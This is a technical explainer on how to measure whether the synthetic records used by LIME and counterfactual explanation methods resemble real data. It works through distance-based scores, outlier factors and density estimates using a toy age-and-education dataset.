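# Measuring whether the synthetic instances behind perturbation-based and counterfactual explanations resemble real data

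## What the synthetic instances are and what makes one plausible

Many machine-learning models are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output. Some methods explain a model's prediction without examining its internals. They give the model made-up records, called synthetic instances, and build an explanation from the results. Perturbation-based methods generate many altered copies of the case being explained, known as its neighbourhood, and summarise how the model's output varies across them. Counterfactual methods search for a single altered record that receives a different, chosen prediction, such as "approved" instead of "refused" for a loan application.

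Both kinds of explanation rely on synthetic records. Plausibility is the degree to which these records, individually or as a set, resemble real data.

A toy dataset illustrates the problem with five real people and three synthetic ones, each described by age and education on scales from 1 to 5.

| Record | Age | Education | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | real |
| B | 2 | 3 | real |
| C | 3 | 2 | real |
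| D | 4 | 5 | real |
| E | 5 | 4 | real |
| P | 3 | 3 | synthetic |
| Q | 1 | 5 | synthetic |
| R | 5 | 5 | synthetic |

Among the real people, education rises with age, with a correlation of 0.8. P is average in both columns, and R follows the trend at its upper end. Q goes against the trend by combining the youngest age with the highest education. A check of each column alone would miss this, because A has the same age as Q and D has the same education.

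### How LIME builds an explanation

The best-known perturbation-based method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME treats the model as a function f that it can query without examining its internals. Suppose f has classified a film review x as negative. LIME explains that classification in four steps.

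1. It perturbs the case. A list of ones and zeros, one per word, records which words are present. LIME draws at random how many words to keep and which ones, and deletes the others. Each draw yields a synthetic instance z with its own list z′. In an image the units are patches of similar pixels, and LIME greys out the patches it drops.
2. It queries the model on every z and stores the output f(z), here the probability of "negative".
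3. It weights each sample by closeness to the case: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. It fits a surrogate, a simple linear model g. A regression technique called Lasso first picks at most K words, and least squares then finds their coefficients by minimising the sum over all samples of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the word pushed the prediction towards "negative". The sum in step 4 penalises disagreement between g and f, most heavily near x, but has no term for whether z reads like a review. Deleting words can turn "the plot is never dull" into "the never dull", and the sum includes the model's output for that fragment like any other.

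LIME perturbs text by deleting words, but for tabular data it draws new values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. LIME divides each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each sample, it picks one bin per column with equal probability, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. It samples each column independently, so even strong correlations between columns leave "no trace" in the samples.

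Q belongs to the lowest age bin and the highest education bin. No real person in the toy data falls in that pair of bins, but one synthetic sample in sixteen does. The LIME package's documentation gives 5,000 samples as the default, so about 310 of them would be people like Q.

The closeness weights do little about this. *Explainability Fact Sheets* describes LIME's default tabular samples as resembling *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019)

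's "global" neighbourhood more than a local one, with the weights as a counterbalance. The counterbalance is mild, since under the formula and default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a sample that differs from the case in every column still gets a weight of about 0.51. LIME weights samples only by their closeness to the case, not by their resemblance to real people, so when it explains A, a sample like Q, which shares A's age bin, gets 0.72, while a sample like the real person D gets 0.51.

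### How a counterfactual search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of the form "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan". To find one, they keep the model f fixed and search for a record x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original case x. The first term is a prediction loss and the second a penalty on change. The search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d they recommend adding up the changes in all columns, each divided by that column's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. This favours answers that alter only a few columns.

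In a toy loan model, the score equals education, and applicants with a score of 5 are approved. A asks what would have to change to get approved. Both columns have a median absolute deviation of 1, so the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in age and education. Changing age adds distance without affecting the score, so age stays at 1. The minimum for education is at 5 − 1/(2λ), which is 4.5 when λ is 1 and 4.95 when λ is 10. As λ grows, the result approaches Q, with age 1 and education 5. The only real person with a score of 5 is D, who is at distance 7 from A, while Q is at distance 4, so minimising distance does not favour D.

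Wachter and colleagues found cruder failures in their 2017 experiment with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. With plain squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, a column that holds only 0 or 1. Once they forced race to 0 or 1, it returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the distance removed these values because the search then changed the exam score instead. Rescaling works column by column, so it would not remove Q.

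They wrote that it matters at least as much that the solution "comes from a 'possible world'" as that it lies close to the case, but their objective has no term for the first requirement. According to Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, many later methods kept the two-part form and added penalties or a learned model of the data to supply that term.

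### Defining plausibility

Altmeyer and colleagues give a formal definition for counterfactuals. Let p(x | y⁺) be the true distribution of records in the target class y⁺, the prediction that the counterfactual is meant to obtain. A counterfactual x′ is plausible if it is a draw from that distribution:

x′ ~ p(x | y⁺)

A perturbed sample has no target class, so the matching condition is that it be a draw from the distribution of real records, p(x). The two conditions can give different results. If a loan model approves someone like B by mistake, that person's record is ordinary among people in general but may be unlike the record of anyone who truly belongs to the approved class.

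Taken literally, the definition describes where a record came from, which can't be determined from the record alone. A search algorithm generated Q rather than drawing it from a population, but a population might still contain someone like Q. In practice, researchers therefore ask how probable such a record would be under p, which they have to estimate from a finite sample. A sample of five people is too small to show whether Q is impossible or merely rare. No estimate is needed to rule out a grade-point average of −1.6, because it falls outside the scale.

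In *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) describe a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. LIME's neighbourhood for this applicant includes a 24-year-old with a doctorate. They call that synthetic customer implausible because education depends on age, and they propose generating neighbourhoods that respect such causal links.

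### One record or a whole set

A counterfactual is usually judged as a single record, because the applicant receives a single record. LIME's surrogate depends on thousands of samples at once, so judging each sample separately is not enough to judge the set. Five copies of P would all be realistic, but a surrogate could not learn from them how the output changes with age, because they are identical. Conversely, one unrealistic record like Q among 5,000 realistic samples would hardly change any score for the whole set.

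A set-level check can detect that P, Q and R together lack the real data's correlation between age and education. Their average age is 3, the same as that of the real people, but the correlation is 0, against 0.8 in the real data.

In an early test on sets, *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's perturbed samples for each of 717 newsgroup texts with the nearest real training texts, using a statistical test of whether two sets come from the same distribution. The test detected a difference for 417 texts with sets of two, and for all 717 with sets of 20 or more. Larger sets make any difference easier to detect, so the rise does not mean that the samples became less realistic. The test also does not identify which samples cause the difference. Because every sample is a cut-down copy of one text, the set would differ from a collection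 of separate texts even if each sample read well.

Evaluators must also choose which real data a neighbourhood should resemble. Rahnama and Boström compared it with real texts near the case being explained. A comparison with the whole training set would require much more variety and could penalise a neighbourhood for being local.

### Other meanings of the word, and two related terms

Much of the literature on explaining language models uses "plausibility" to describe the explanation, not the synthetic records behind it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and contrast it with how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They warn against confusing the two, because a judge who relies on a convincing but inaccurate explanation of a prediction about reoffending may be worse off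 than with no explanation. The usage continues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but fail to capture the computations behind the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) words the definition slightly differently, as coherence with human reasoning.

In a second usage, plausibility means agreement with reasons that people have marked. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) supplies seven text datasets in which annotators marked the snippets that support each label, and it scores agreement with those snippets separately from faithfulness. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists common scores under plausibility, including intersection over union, which is the number of words that both the explanation and the annotator picked divided by the number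 that either picked. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, separates plausibility from fidelity by the source of the reference answer. Comparing an explanation with the right reason measures fidelity if the construction of the dataset fixes that reason, and plausibility if people supplied it. The two usages overlap because researchers often measure persuasiveness by resemblance to human highlights, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes.

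An explanation can be plausible in these senses even when the synthetic instances behind it are unrealistic. In Cinquini and Guidotti's bank example, LIME's explanation names low education as the main reason for the refusal. A loan officer might find that convincing and might have marked the same reason, yet the samples behind it include the 24-year-old with a doctorate. Whether people find a synthetic record itself believable is a separate question.

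Fidelity is how well an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. LIME measures a surrogate's fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. It computes R² on the synthetic neighbourhood, so the value can be high even when the synthetic instances are unrealistic. A counterfactual that the model assigns to the target class automatically has full fidelity, so Altmeyer and colleagues also ask for faithfulness, meaning consistency with what the model has learned about that class.

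Stability is how little an explanation changes across repeated runs, similar cases or retrained models. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list instability among LIME's main problems, and random sampling is one cause. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) define stability across similar cases by requiring that the difference between two explanations be at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases.

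### Why realism might matter

One argument for using plausible instances is that a model's output for a record unlike real data may be arbitrary, because training fits the outputs to real records and constrains them only loosely elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues pointed to altered images that look unchanged to a person but receive a drastically different label, apparently because they lie slightly outside the space of real images.

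The toy data show how this could make LIME's explanation misleading. Suppose one model scores everyone by education, and a second does the same except that it returns 0 for anyone in the lowest age bin with education above 4. The two models agree on all five real people. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with many equally weighted samples, LIME's coefficients approach 4/3 times the gap between the average output in the case's own bin and the average output overall. If the midpoint of each education bin is used as its typical value, the coefficient for A's age is 0 under the first model and about −1.1 under the second. LIME would report that youth counts against A, but the whole effect would come from synthetic people like Q. That report describes the second model's code correctly but is wrong about how the model treats the real people it scores.

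Unrealistic samples do not always do damage. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that for a linear model, LIME's explanation is proportional to the model's true coefficients, even though the sampling ignores every correlation. The damage depends on the model behaving differently away from the data than near it, and recent work on text suggests that this happens often enough to matter. *LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes a basic weakness of standard perturbation methods to "broken" text, and replaces deletion with fluent rewriting by a language model. It reports scores 34 to 135 per cent above standard LIME's across sentiment, toxicity and syntax tasks. The method also chooses what to rewrite differently, so fluency may not account for the entire gain.

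The other argument is that people who receive an explanation may want to act on it. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the outcome next time. An impossible record cannot show someone how to change the outcome, since no student can raise a grade-point average to 8.4, and A cannot gain the highest education while remaining the youngest.

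A counterfactual can be realistic and still give advice that a person cannot follow. In some of the law-school counterfactuals, a Black student's predicted score would be average if the student had a higher exam result and were white. People matching that description exist, so the record is realistic, but the student cannot act on it. The counterfactual is still useful as evidence that the prediction depends on race.

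Realism may be the wrong requirement for counterfactuals used to contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues defended treating columns as independent partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check their files for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes one entry does not adjust the others to match, so the record that exposes the error may have a combination of values that no ordinary applicant has.

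## Distance to real records

The simplest way to estimate a synthetic instance's plausibility from a finite sample is to measure its distance from the real records in that sample. Several scores do this, and they differ mainly in how many of those records they include.

### The basic scores

Let z be a synthetic instance, X a set of real records and d a distance between two records. The most direct score is the distance to the nearest real record:

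nearest(z) = min d(z, x), over all x in X

Lower values mean greater plausibility. Using straight-line distance in the toy data, P is 1 away from both B and C, and R is 1 away from both D and E. Q is 2.24 away from its nearest real person, B. Q, the record that goes against the trend, therefore gets the worst score, although nobody had to specify the trend.

LIME needs a score for a whole neighbourhood. Cinquini and Guidotti average the nearest distance over all N samples and call the result the average minimum distance (AMD):

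AMD = (1/N) · Σ min d(zᵢ, x), over all x in X except the explained case

Without that exception, samples could score well just because they barely differ from the case. The AMD is 1.41 if P, Q and R form the neighbourhood of A, but 1.67 if they form the neighbourhood of B, because Q's nearest remaining person is then D, at a distance of 3. AMD does not measure variety, so 5,000 copies of B would score 0, the best possible value, as a neighbourhood of A.

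One nearby record is thin evidence, so another score averages the distances to the k nearest records x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₖ₎:

closeness(z) = (1/k) · Σ d(z, x₍ⱼ₎), for j = 1 to k

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) lists this metric among seven widely used automated metrics. In *CountARFactuals*, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) describe a 2020 version in which the k distances can have different weights. Its default k is 1, which makes it the same as the nearest-record score.

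For a counterfactual, the relevant real records are those in the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues average the distance over a sample X₊ of all of them:

implausibility(z) = (1/|X₊|) · Σ d(z, x), over all x in X₊

One approach averages the distance to all target-class records, because the nearest record might itself be an outlier. *CONFEX* (2025) averages over only the closest 10 per cent of those records. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) averages over the whole class but uses absolute instead of straight-line distances, and it adds a score that compares whole sets.

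### Distance relative to local spacing

A distance of 2.24 means little unless one knows how far apart real people are. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, proposed a ratio that takes this into account. Let a be the nearest training record that belongs to the counterfactual's class and that the model classifies correctly. Then

ratio(z) = d(z, a) / min d(a, x), over all other such records x

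The denominator is the distance from a to its own nearest neighbour. A ratio near 1 means z is about as close to the data as a real record is. The formula is the one-neighbour case of the local outlier factor, a general score for detecting outliers. Laugel's group called the property "proximity", which now usually means closeness to the original case.

In the toy data, B and C are 1.41 apart, as are D and E. If all five people belong to one class, the scores are as follows.

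| Record | Nearest record | Mean of two nearest | Laugel ratio | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.86 |
| Q | 2.24 | 2.62 | 1.58 | 3.39 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.97 |

Laugel and colleagues tried the ratio on a two-column version of the iris flower data. For one flower, an algorithm that searches for the closest record of another class produced a counterfactual with a ratio of 0.82. An algorithm that maximises the predicted probability within a set distance produced one with a ratio of 12.98. Over the whole test set, 86.7 per cent of the second algorithm's counterfactuals had ratios between 0 and 3, but a few failures reached about 14, which an average would have hidden.

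The ratio requires at least two distinct records in the class. The toy loan model approves only D, so D has no neighbour in the approved class and the denominator is undefined. If the nearest record has an exact duplicate, the denominator is zero. Duplicates are common in tables with few columns or coarse categories.

Other ways of rescaling can discard the information that the score is meant to capture. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025), a counterfactual method for neural networks, takes the distances to the k nearest neighbours, subtracts the smallest from each, and divides by the gap between the smallest and the largest. The result lies between 0 and 1 but no longer depends on how far away the neighbours are. With k = 3, P scores 0.33, and so would a person with age 50 and education 50 on scales that stop at 5. On a credit-approval dataset, GradCFA scored 0.37 and DiCE, a widely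 used method that generates several different counterfactuals at once, scored 0.51. Under the published formula, that difference is not evidence that GradCFA's records were closer to real applicants.

### Units, categories and the number of columns

All these scores depend on the choice of d, and d depends on units. Suppose each point on the toy age scale stands for ten years. If we record age in years instead, a one-point difference in age counts ten times as much as a one-point difference in education. Q's nearest neighbour becomes A, who has the same age, at a distance of 4. A's own nearest neighbour is 10.2 away, so Q's ratio falls from 1.58 to 0.39, which makes this implausible record look ordinary.

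The usual remedy is to divide each column by a measure of its spread, such as the median absolute deviation (MAD) that Wachter and colleagues recommended. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a common form for tables with both numerical and categorical columns:

d(x, x′) = ½ · (mean of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ over numerical columns + share of categorical columns that differ)

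If more than half the records share one value, as could happen in a column for investment income, MADᵢ is zero and the formula divides by zero.

Gower's distance, another common choice, divides each numerical difference by the column's range, counts any categorical mismatch as 1 and averages over all columns. In the toy data, B and C differ by 0.25 in age and 0.25 in education. If the table also had a column for region, living in different regions would count as 1, as much as the age gap between the youngest and the oldest person. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) describes this bias towards categorical columns as well known, and shows that several other common combinations of distance and scaling can be biased too. A synthetic record may therefore get a low distance because its categories match those of a real record, even if its numbers are unusual.

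Adding columns causes a separate problem, known as distance concentration. If columns are independent and uniformly distributed, the squared distance between two random records is a sum of independent terms. Its mean grows in proportion to the number of columns, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The standard deviation falls from 84 per cent of the mean with two columns to 12 per cent with 100, so near and far records become hard to tell apart. Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, conclude that nearest-neighbour search with three classical families of distance becomes meaningless as dimensions increase.

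The problem is less severe than this calculation implies, because real columns are rarely independent. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) treats data as an underlying truth plus noise, and finds that neighbours can still be correct even when noise dominates the distances. This finding supports methods that only need to find the right neighbour more than it supports plausibility scores, which report the distance itself.

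### Outliers, gaps and copied records

A single odd record can make a nearby synthetic one look plausible. For example, a sixth real person, F, with age 2 and education 5, would be 2 away from the nearest other real person. Q is 1 away from F, so adding F would make Q's nearest distance equal to that of P and R. Q's ratio would become 1/2, which is better than their 0.71. The ratio makes the problem worse because it divides by the distance from F to the nearest other real person, which is large for an isolated record.

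The average distance to the whole class is less sensitive to F. Q's average falls from 3.39 to 2.99, which is still the highest of the three but only just above R's 2.98. But averaging favours central points over typical ones. With the original five people, P's average of 1.86 is lower than any real person's, even if each person's distance of zero to themselves is included. B and C have the lowest averages among the real people, at 1.93. If each real person is compared only with the other four, A averages 3.62, which makes A appear less plausible than Q.

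The problem is greater when a class contains separate groups. If the class consists of two tight groups of equal size, every point on the line between them has almost the same average distance to the class's records. A record halfway across the empty gap therefore scores about as well as a member of either group.

Scores based on a few neighbours can also miss gaps in the data. Dandl and colleagues point out that a search for a record close to both the original case and one real record may end in a region with little data. To see how much this matters, they ran a 2024 experiment on datasets with 2 to 20 columns, generated from known distributions so they could calculate the true likelihood of each counterfactual. The distance score was a usable but loose guide to likelihood, with a median rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.84 for their own density estimate.

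A method can get a perfect score by copying a real record. FACE, a counterfactual method that returns records from the training set, had a nearest distance of 0.000 on all seven datasets for which Sokol and colleagues report results. It would score zero whichever training record it returned. In the toy data, a copy of D scores 0 as advice to A, even though no real person is farther from A than D is. Copying also reveals one person's record to another. Measuring the distance to real records that the method has not used would remove the automatic zero, but not the privacy problem.

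### Replacing distance with uncertainty

Sokol and colleagues argue that distance to real records is an unreliable proxy for uncertainty. A generic distance may not reflect which records the model treats as similar, and a method that uses the same flawed distance to generate and evaluate counterfactuals can produce misleadingly good results. They propose assessing the model's epistemic uncertainty about a record instead.

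This requires separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real overlap between classes, which more records of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. To estimate them, Sokol's group train an ensemble, a collection of models fitted to the same task, and query every member:

- total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction
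- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies
- epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part

Suppose two models each give an applicant a 50 per cent chance of approval. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead gives 0 per cent and the other 100 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent and the total still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because each model is certain and they disagree. On this proposal, a counterfactual is plausible if its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. An unusual record can therefore qualify if the models agree about it, whereas a distance score would rate it as less plausible.

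The experiments show that the replacement is incomplete. Sokol's group used ensembles of 20 small neural networks on nine datasets, keeping only the continuous columns. On breast-cancer data, counterfactuals found through uncertainty alone were on average 780 away from the nearest real record, while DiCE's were 0.77 away. The group attributes weak results on this score to the score's reliance on distance. That explanation seems insufficient here, because the real records that FACE returned for the same data were on average only 2.2 away from the original cases. The ensemble members probably agreed about records far outside the data. Adding a distance term to the search reduced the distance to the nearest real record from 4.5 to 0.07 on diabetes data, but only from 780 to 754 on breast-cancer data.

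Sokol's group acknowledge that a linear model becomes more certain the further a record lies from its decision boundary, even where there was no training data. Epistemic uncertainty can indicate plausibility only if the models become less certain away from the data, and some kinds of model do not.

### Realistic records and unrealistic changes

Distance to real records cannot detect advice that a person is unable to follow. To become like C, E would have to grow younger, but C is a real person, so the distance to the nearest real record is 0. Ordinary distances are also symmetric, so the distance from E to C equals the distance from C to E, even though only the change from C to E is possible.

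Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, compare the proposed change with changes that real people have undergone. They take records of the same people at two points in time and subtract the earlier from the later, which gives an observed change Δᵢ for each person. For a case x and a counterfactual x′, the longitudinal distance is

L(x, x′) = (1/s) · Σ ‖(x′ − x) − Δᵢ‖, over the s observed changes closest to x′ − x

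Suppose three people in a follow-up changed by (+1, 0), (+1, +1) and (+2, +1) in age and education, and s is 1. To become like E, C would have to change by (+2, +2), which is 1 away from the closest observed change. The reverse change, from E to C, is (−2, −2), which is 3.61 away from its closest observed change. Setting s above 1 averages over several observed changes, which keeps one rare life history from determining the score.

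Asemota and Hooker tested the measure on hospital records from MIMIC-III, a public dataset. A model used 1,350 columns recorded at admission to predict acute respiratory failure within four hours, and the observed changes were calculated from measurements taken four hours later. DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each patient predicted to develop the condition. The measure divided the change in each column by how much that column typically changed, so altering a column that never changed in the observed data produced a value above 100,000.

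When DiCE could alter any column, 74 per cent of its counterfactuals exceeded that value, and about half altered something a patient cannot change, such as religion. Fewer than a third of patients received at least one counterfactual made up only of changes that appear in the data. No counterfactual scored above 20 when DiCE could alter only vital signs, but it then found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients.

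The same conflict between plausibility and validity appeared when the researchers used the measure to guide the search on census data about income. In the standard search, 93 per cent of counterfactuals reached the target, a predicted income above $50,000, but 84 per cent altered a fixed characteristic such as nationality. In the longitudinal search, no counterfactual altered a fixed characteristic, but only 53 per cent reached the target. The absence of such alterations is weak evidence, because the census data had no follow-up and the researchers simulated one in which those characteristics never changed. The drop in validity is more informative. The longitudinal search found no valid counterfactual for 22 per cent of people, which suggests that the model's predictions for them depended heavily on things they could not change.

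An observed change is not necessarily one that a person chose or could repeat. Vital signs can improve because of treatment, and a worker may change occupation after losing a job. Asemota and Hooker also warn that people who receive recommendations may change differently from people who were only observed.

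## Density estimates and outlier scores

The Laugel ratio compares a record's distance from the data with the spacing around a single neighbour. Outlier scores make a similar comparison using several neighbours, and density estimates fit a probability distribution to all the real records.

### The local outlier factor

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced the local outlier factor (LOF) in 2000 to find records that are isolated compared with their neighbours. The calculation uses a chosen number of neighbours, k, and has four steps.

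1. The k-distance of a real record o is the distance from o to its k-th nearest fellow record.
2. The reachability distance from z to o is either d(z, o) or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger. All records very close to o therefore count as equally close, which smooths out chance differences at short range.
3. The local reachability density, lrd(z), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from z to its k nearest real records.
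4. LOF(z) is the average lrd of those k records, divided by lrd(z).

A value near 1 means that z's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours, while a value well above 1 means z's surroundings are sparser.

In the toy data with k = 2, the k-distance is 2.24 for A, B and C and 2.83 for D and E. Q's two nearest people are B and D, at reachability distances of 2.24 and 3. These average 2.62, so Q's density is 1/2.62, or 0.38. The densities of B and D are 0.45 and 0.35, which average 0.40. Q's LOF is therefore 0.40/0.38, or about 1.05, while P and R both score 1.00. LOF barely separates Q from them because, with only five people in the data, their surroundings are almost as sparse as Q's.

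The choice of k can even reverse the ranking.

| k | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.02 |

With k = 1, Q's score equals its Laugel ratio, but P and R, whose ratios are 0.71, score 1 because reachability distance sets a minimum. With k = 3, Q has a lower outlier score than R. LOF does detect gross errors. With k = 2, a person with age 50 and education 50 on the five-point scales would score about 23.

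### Isolation forests and angles

An isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed in 2008, detects outliers without computing distances. Each tree splits the data at a random value in a randomly chosen column, and repeats this until every record is alone. Outliers tend to need few splits, so the score depends on the average number of splits over many trees. A common version of the score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with positive values for normal records.

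Because each cut involves one column, the method can miss unusual combinations. In trees grown on the five real people, a record with P's values passes through 3.0 cuts on average before it reaches a branch with only one person, compared with about 2.1 for both Q and R. Q and R have lower counts because each is at a corner of the data, but the counts barely reflect that only Q's corner goes against the trend.

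Angle-based outlier detection, also from 2008, measures how much the angles between pairs of real records vary when viewed from a given record. The angles vary widely for a record in the middle of the data and little for one far outside, because all the real records then lie in roughly the same direction. The five people lie on all sides of P, but they fit within a right angle when viewed from Q or R. The usual version also gives more weight to nearby records, which makes R, with two people at a distance of 1, less of an outlier than Q.

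### Gaussian densities and mixtures

A Gaussian density can take the correlation between columns into account directly. For two columns it is

p(x) = exp(−m²/2) / (2π · √det Σ), where m² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean, Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, and m is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction.

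The five real people have a mean of (3, 3), a variance of 2 in each column and a covariance of 1.6. If a and b are a record's deviations from the mean in age and education, its squared Mahalanobis distance is m² = (2a² + 2b² − 3.2ab)/1.44. Q has deviations of −2 and 2, so its m² is 20. R has deviations of 2 and 2, so its m² is 2.2. Both records are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean, but the Gaussian density at R is about 7,000 times the density at Q.

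Q's m² does not depend on units. Recording age in years made Q look ordinary on the Laugel ratio, but m² stays at 20 because the variance and covariance rescale along with the ages. However, m² is very sensitive to who is in the sample. Adding one real person with Q's values would reduce the correlation from 0.8 to 0.35 and Q's m² from 20 to 3.8.

A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it has the same flaw as the average distance. If a class consists of two equal groups, the fitted peak lies in the empty gap between them. A Gaussian mixture sums several Gaussians, each with its own mean and spread. If the centres of two groups are six standard deviations apart, the mixture's density halfway between them is only about 2 per cent of its density at either centre.

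Artelt and Hammer used mixtures in 2020 to add a minimum density to the counterfactual search. They look for the closest record x′ that obtains the target class y′ and also satisfies

p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ

where δ is a chosen threshold. To simplify the search, they replace the sum of the Gaussians with the largest single term. The condition then limits the Mahalanobis distance to one component, so they solve a separate problem for each component and keep the closest answer. Users must choose the number of components in advance, and the method has difficulty with many columns.

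### Normalizing flows and the PPCEF threshold

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between real records and a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. To find the density of a record x, one transforms it back to its simple counterpart z, looks up the density there, and corrects for how much the transformation stretches space:

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J|

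J is the matrix of derivatives of the transformation from z to x. A flow with several layers subtracts one such term per layer.

The fitted toy Gaussian is a flow with one linear layer, whose stretching factor is √1.44 = 1.2. Q's counterpart z has a squared length of 20, so Q's log density is −1.84 − 10 − 0.18 = −12.0, compared with −3.1 for R and −2.0 for P. Flows used in practice replace the linear layer with flexible ones, so they can fit data that forms curved or separate groups.

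Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, used a flow to impose the same minimum density. Their method, PPCEF, minimises

d(x₀, x′) + λ · [max(0.5 + ε − q(x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

where x₀ is the original case, q(x′) is the model's probability for the target class, ε is a small margin and λ is a large weight. The first term in brackets disappears once the model predicts the target class, and the second once the density reaches δ. After that, only the distance matters, so the search has no reason to move further towards the peak. It starts at the original case and follows the gradient while the flow stays fixed.

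The threshold δ is the median density of the training data, so about half the real training records fall below it and fail. In the toy data, treated as one class, the median person is A, with an m² of 2.2. P passes, R just passes because its m² equals A's, and Q fails. D and E also fail, although they are real records. The rule therefore requires a record to be more typical than many real ones, which is stricter than requiring it to be possible.

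In the 2024 experiments on seven numerical datasets with a logistic regression model, at least 99 per cent of PPCEF's counterfactuals met the threshold on every dataset, compared with 0 to 39 per cent of those from Wachter and colleagues' method. PPCEF's counterfactuals were more plausible but less close to the original inputs. On images of handwritten digits, their total change averaged 8.3, compared with 2.5 for the Wachter method.

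Artelt and Hammer's method met the threshold for at most 40 per cent of its counterfactuals, although it also imposes a minimum density. This is possibly because the method estimates density with a Gaussian mixture, whereas the evaluation used a flow. Whether a counterfactual passes such a test may depend on the density estimator used.

### Why the most probable record need not be typical

P has the highest density of any possible record, but no real person matches it. Its m² is 0, while the five real people have an average m² of 2 and a minimum of 1.4.

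With two columns this is not unusual, since about a fifth of the people drawn from the fitted Gaussian would have an m² below 0.5. The gap grows with the number of columns. With 100 independent standard Gaussian columns, m² averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so a record that is average in every column has an m² of 0, about seven standard deviations below the mean. Its density is e⁵⁰ times that of a typical record, but such records are still very rare because there is far less volume near the peak than further out.

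A typical record therefore has a density neither much lower nor much higher than those of real records. R is the most typical of the three toy records, because its m² differs from the average by 0.2, compared with 2 for P and 18 for Q. A score that treats higher density as better would rank P first.

The location of the density's peak also depends on the scale used to record a column. Suppose the natural logarithm of income has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The density peaks at the median income on the log scale, but at only 37 per cent of the median on the original scale. Le Lan and Dinh argued in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that, because of this dependence, even an exact density cannot identify outliers without further assumptions.

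Experiments have shown the same problem with real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The flow gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to the kind of images it was trained on. The researchers attributed this partly to the pixel values of the house-number images, which have a similar average but vary less, so the images lie closer to the middle of the distribution, as P does in the toy data.

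Some of that group responded in 2019 with a typicality test, which flags a batch of records if its average log-likelihood is too low or too high. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead defended the use of density to detect outliers. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), they argued that the failures are more plausibly caused by errors in the fitted model than by a flaw in that principle, and that even small errors can cause them. If they are right, a better density estimate would solve the problem, but someone using an existing flow would still be affected by its errors.

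Defenders can also point out that tables have far fewer columns than images have pixels. In the 2024 experiment by Dandl and colleagues, on tables with up to 20 columns, an estimated density followed the true likelihood more closely than a distance score did. That estimate came from a random forest, so the result supports density scores in general more than flows. PPCEF's threshold also partly answers the objection, because it does not reward density above the median. However, it has no upper limit and would accept P.

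### Four ways to report LOF

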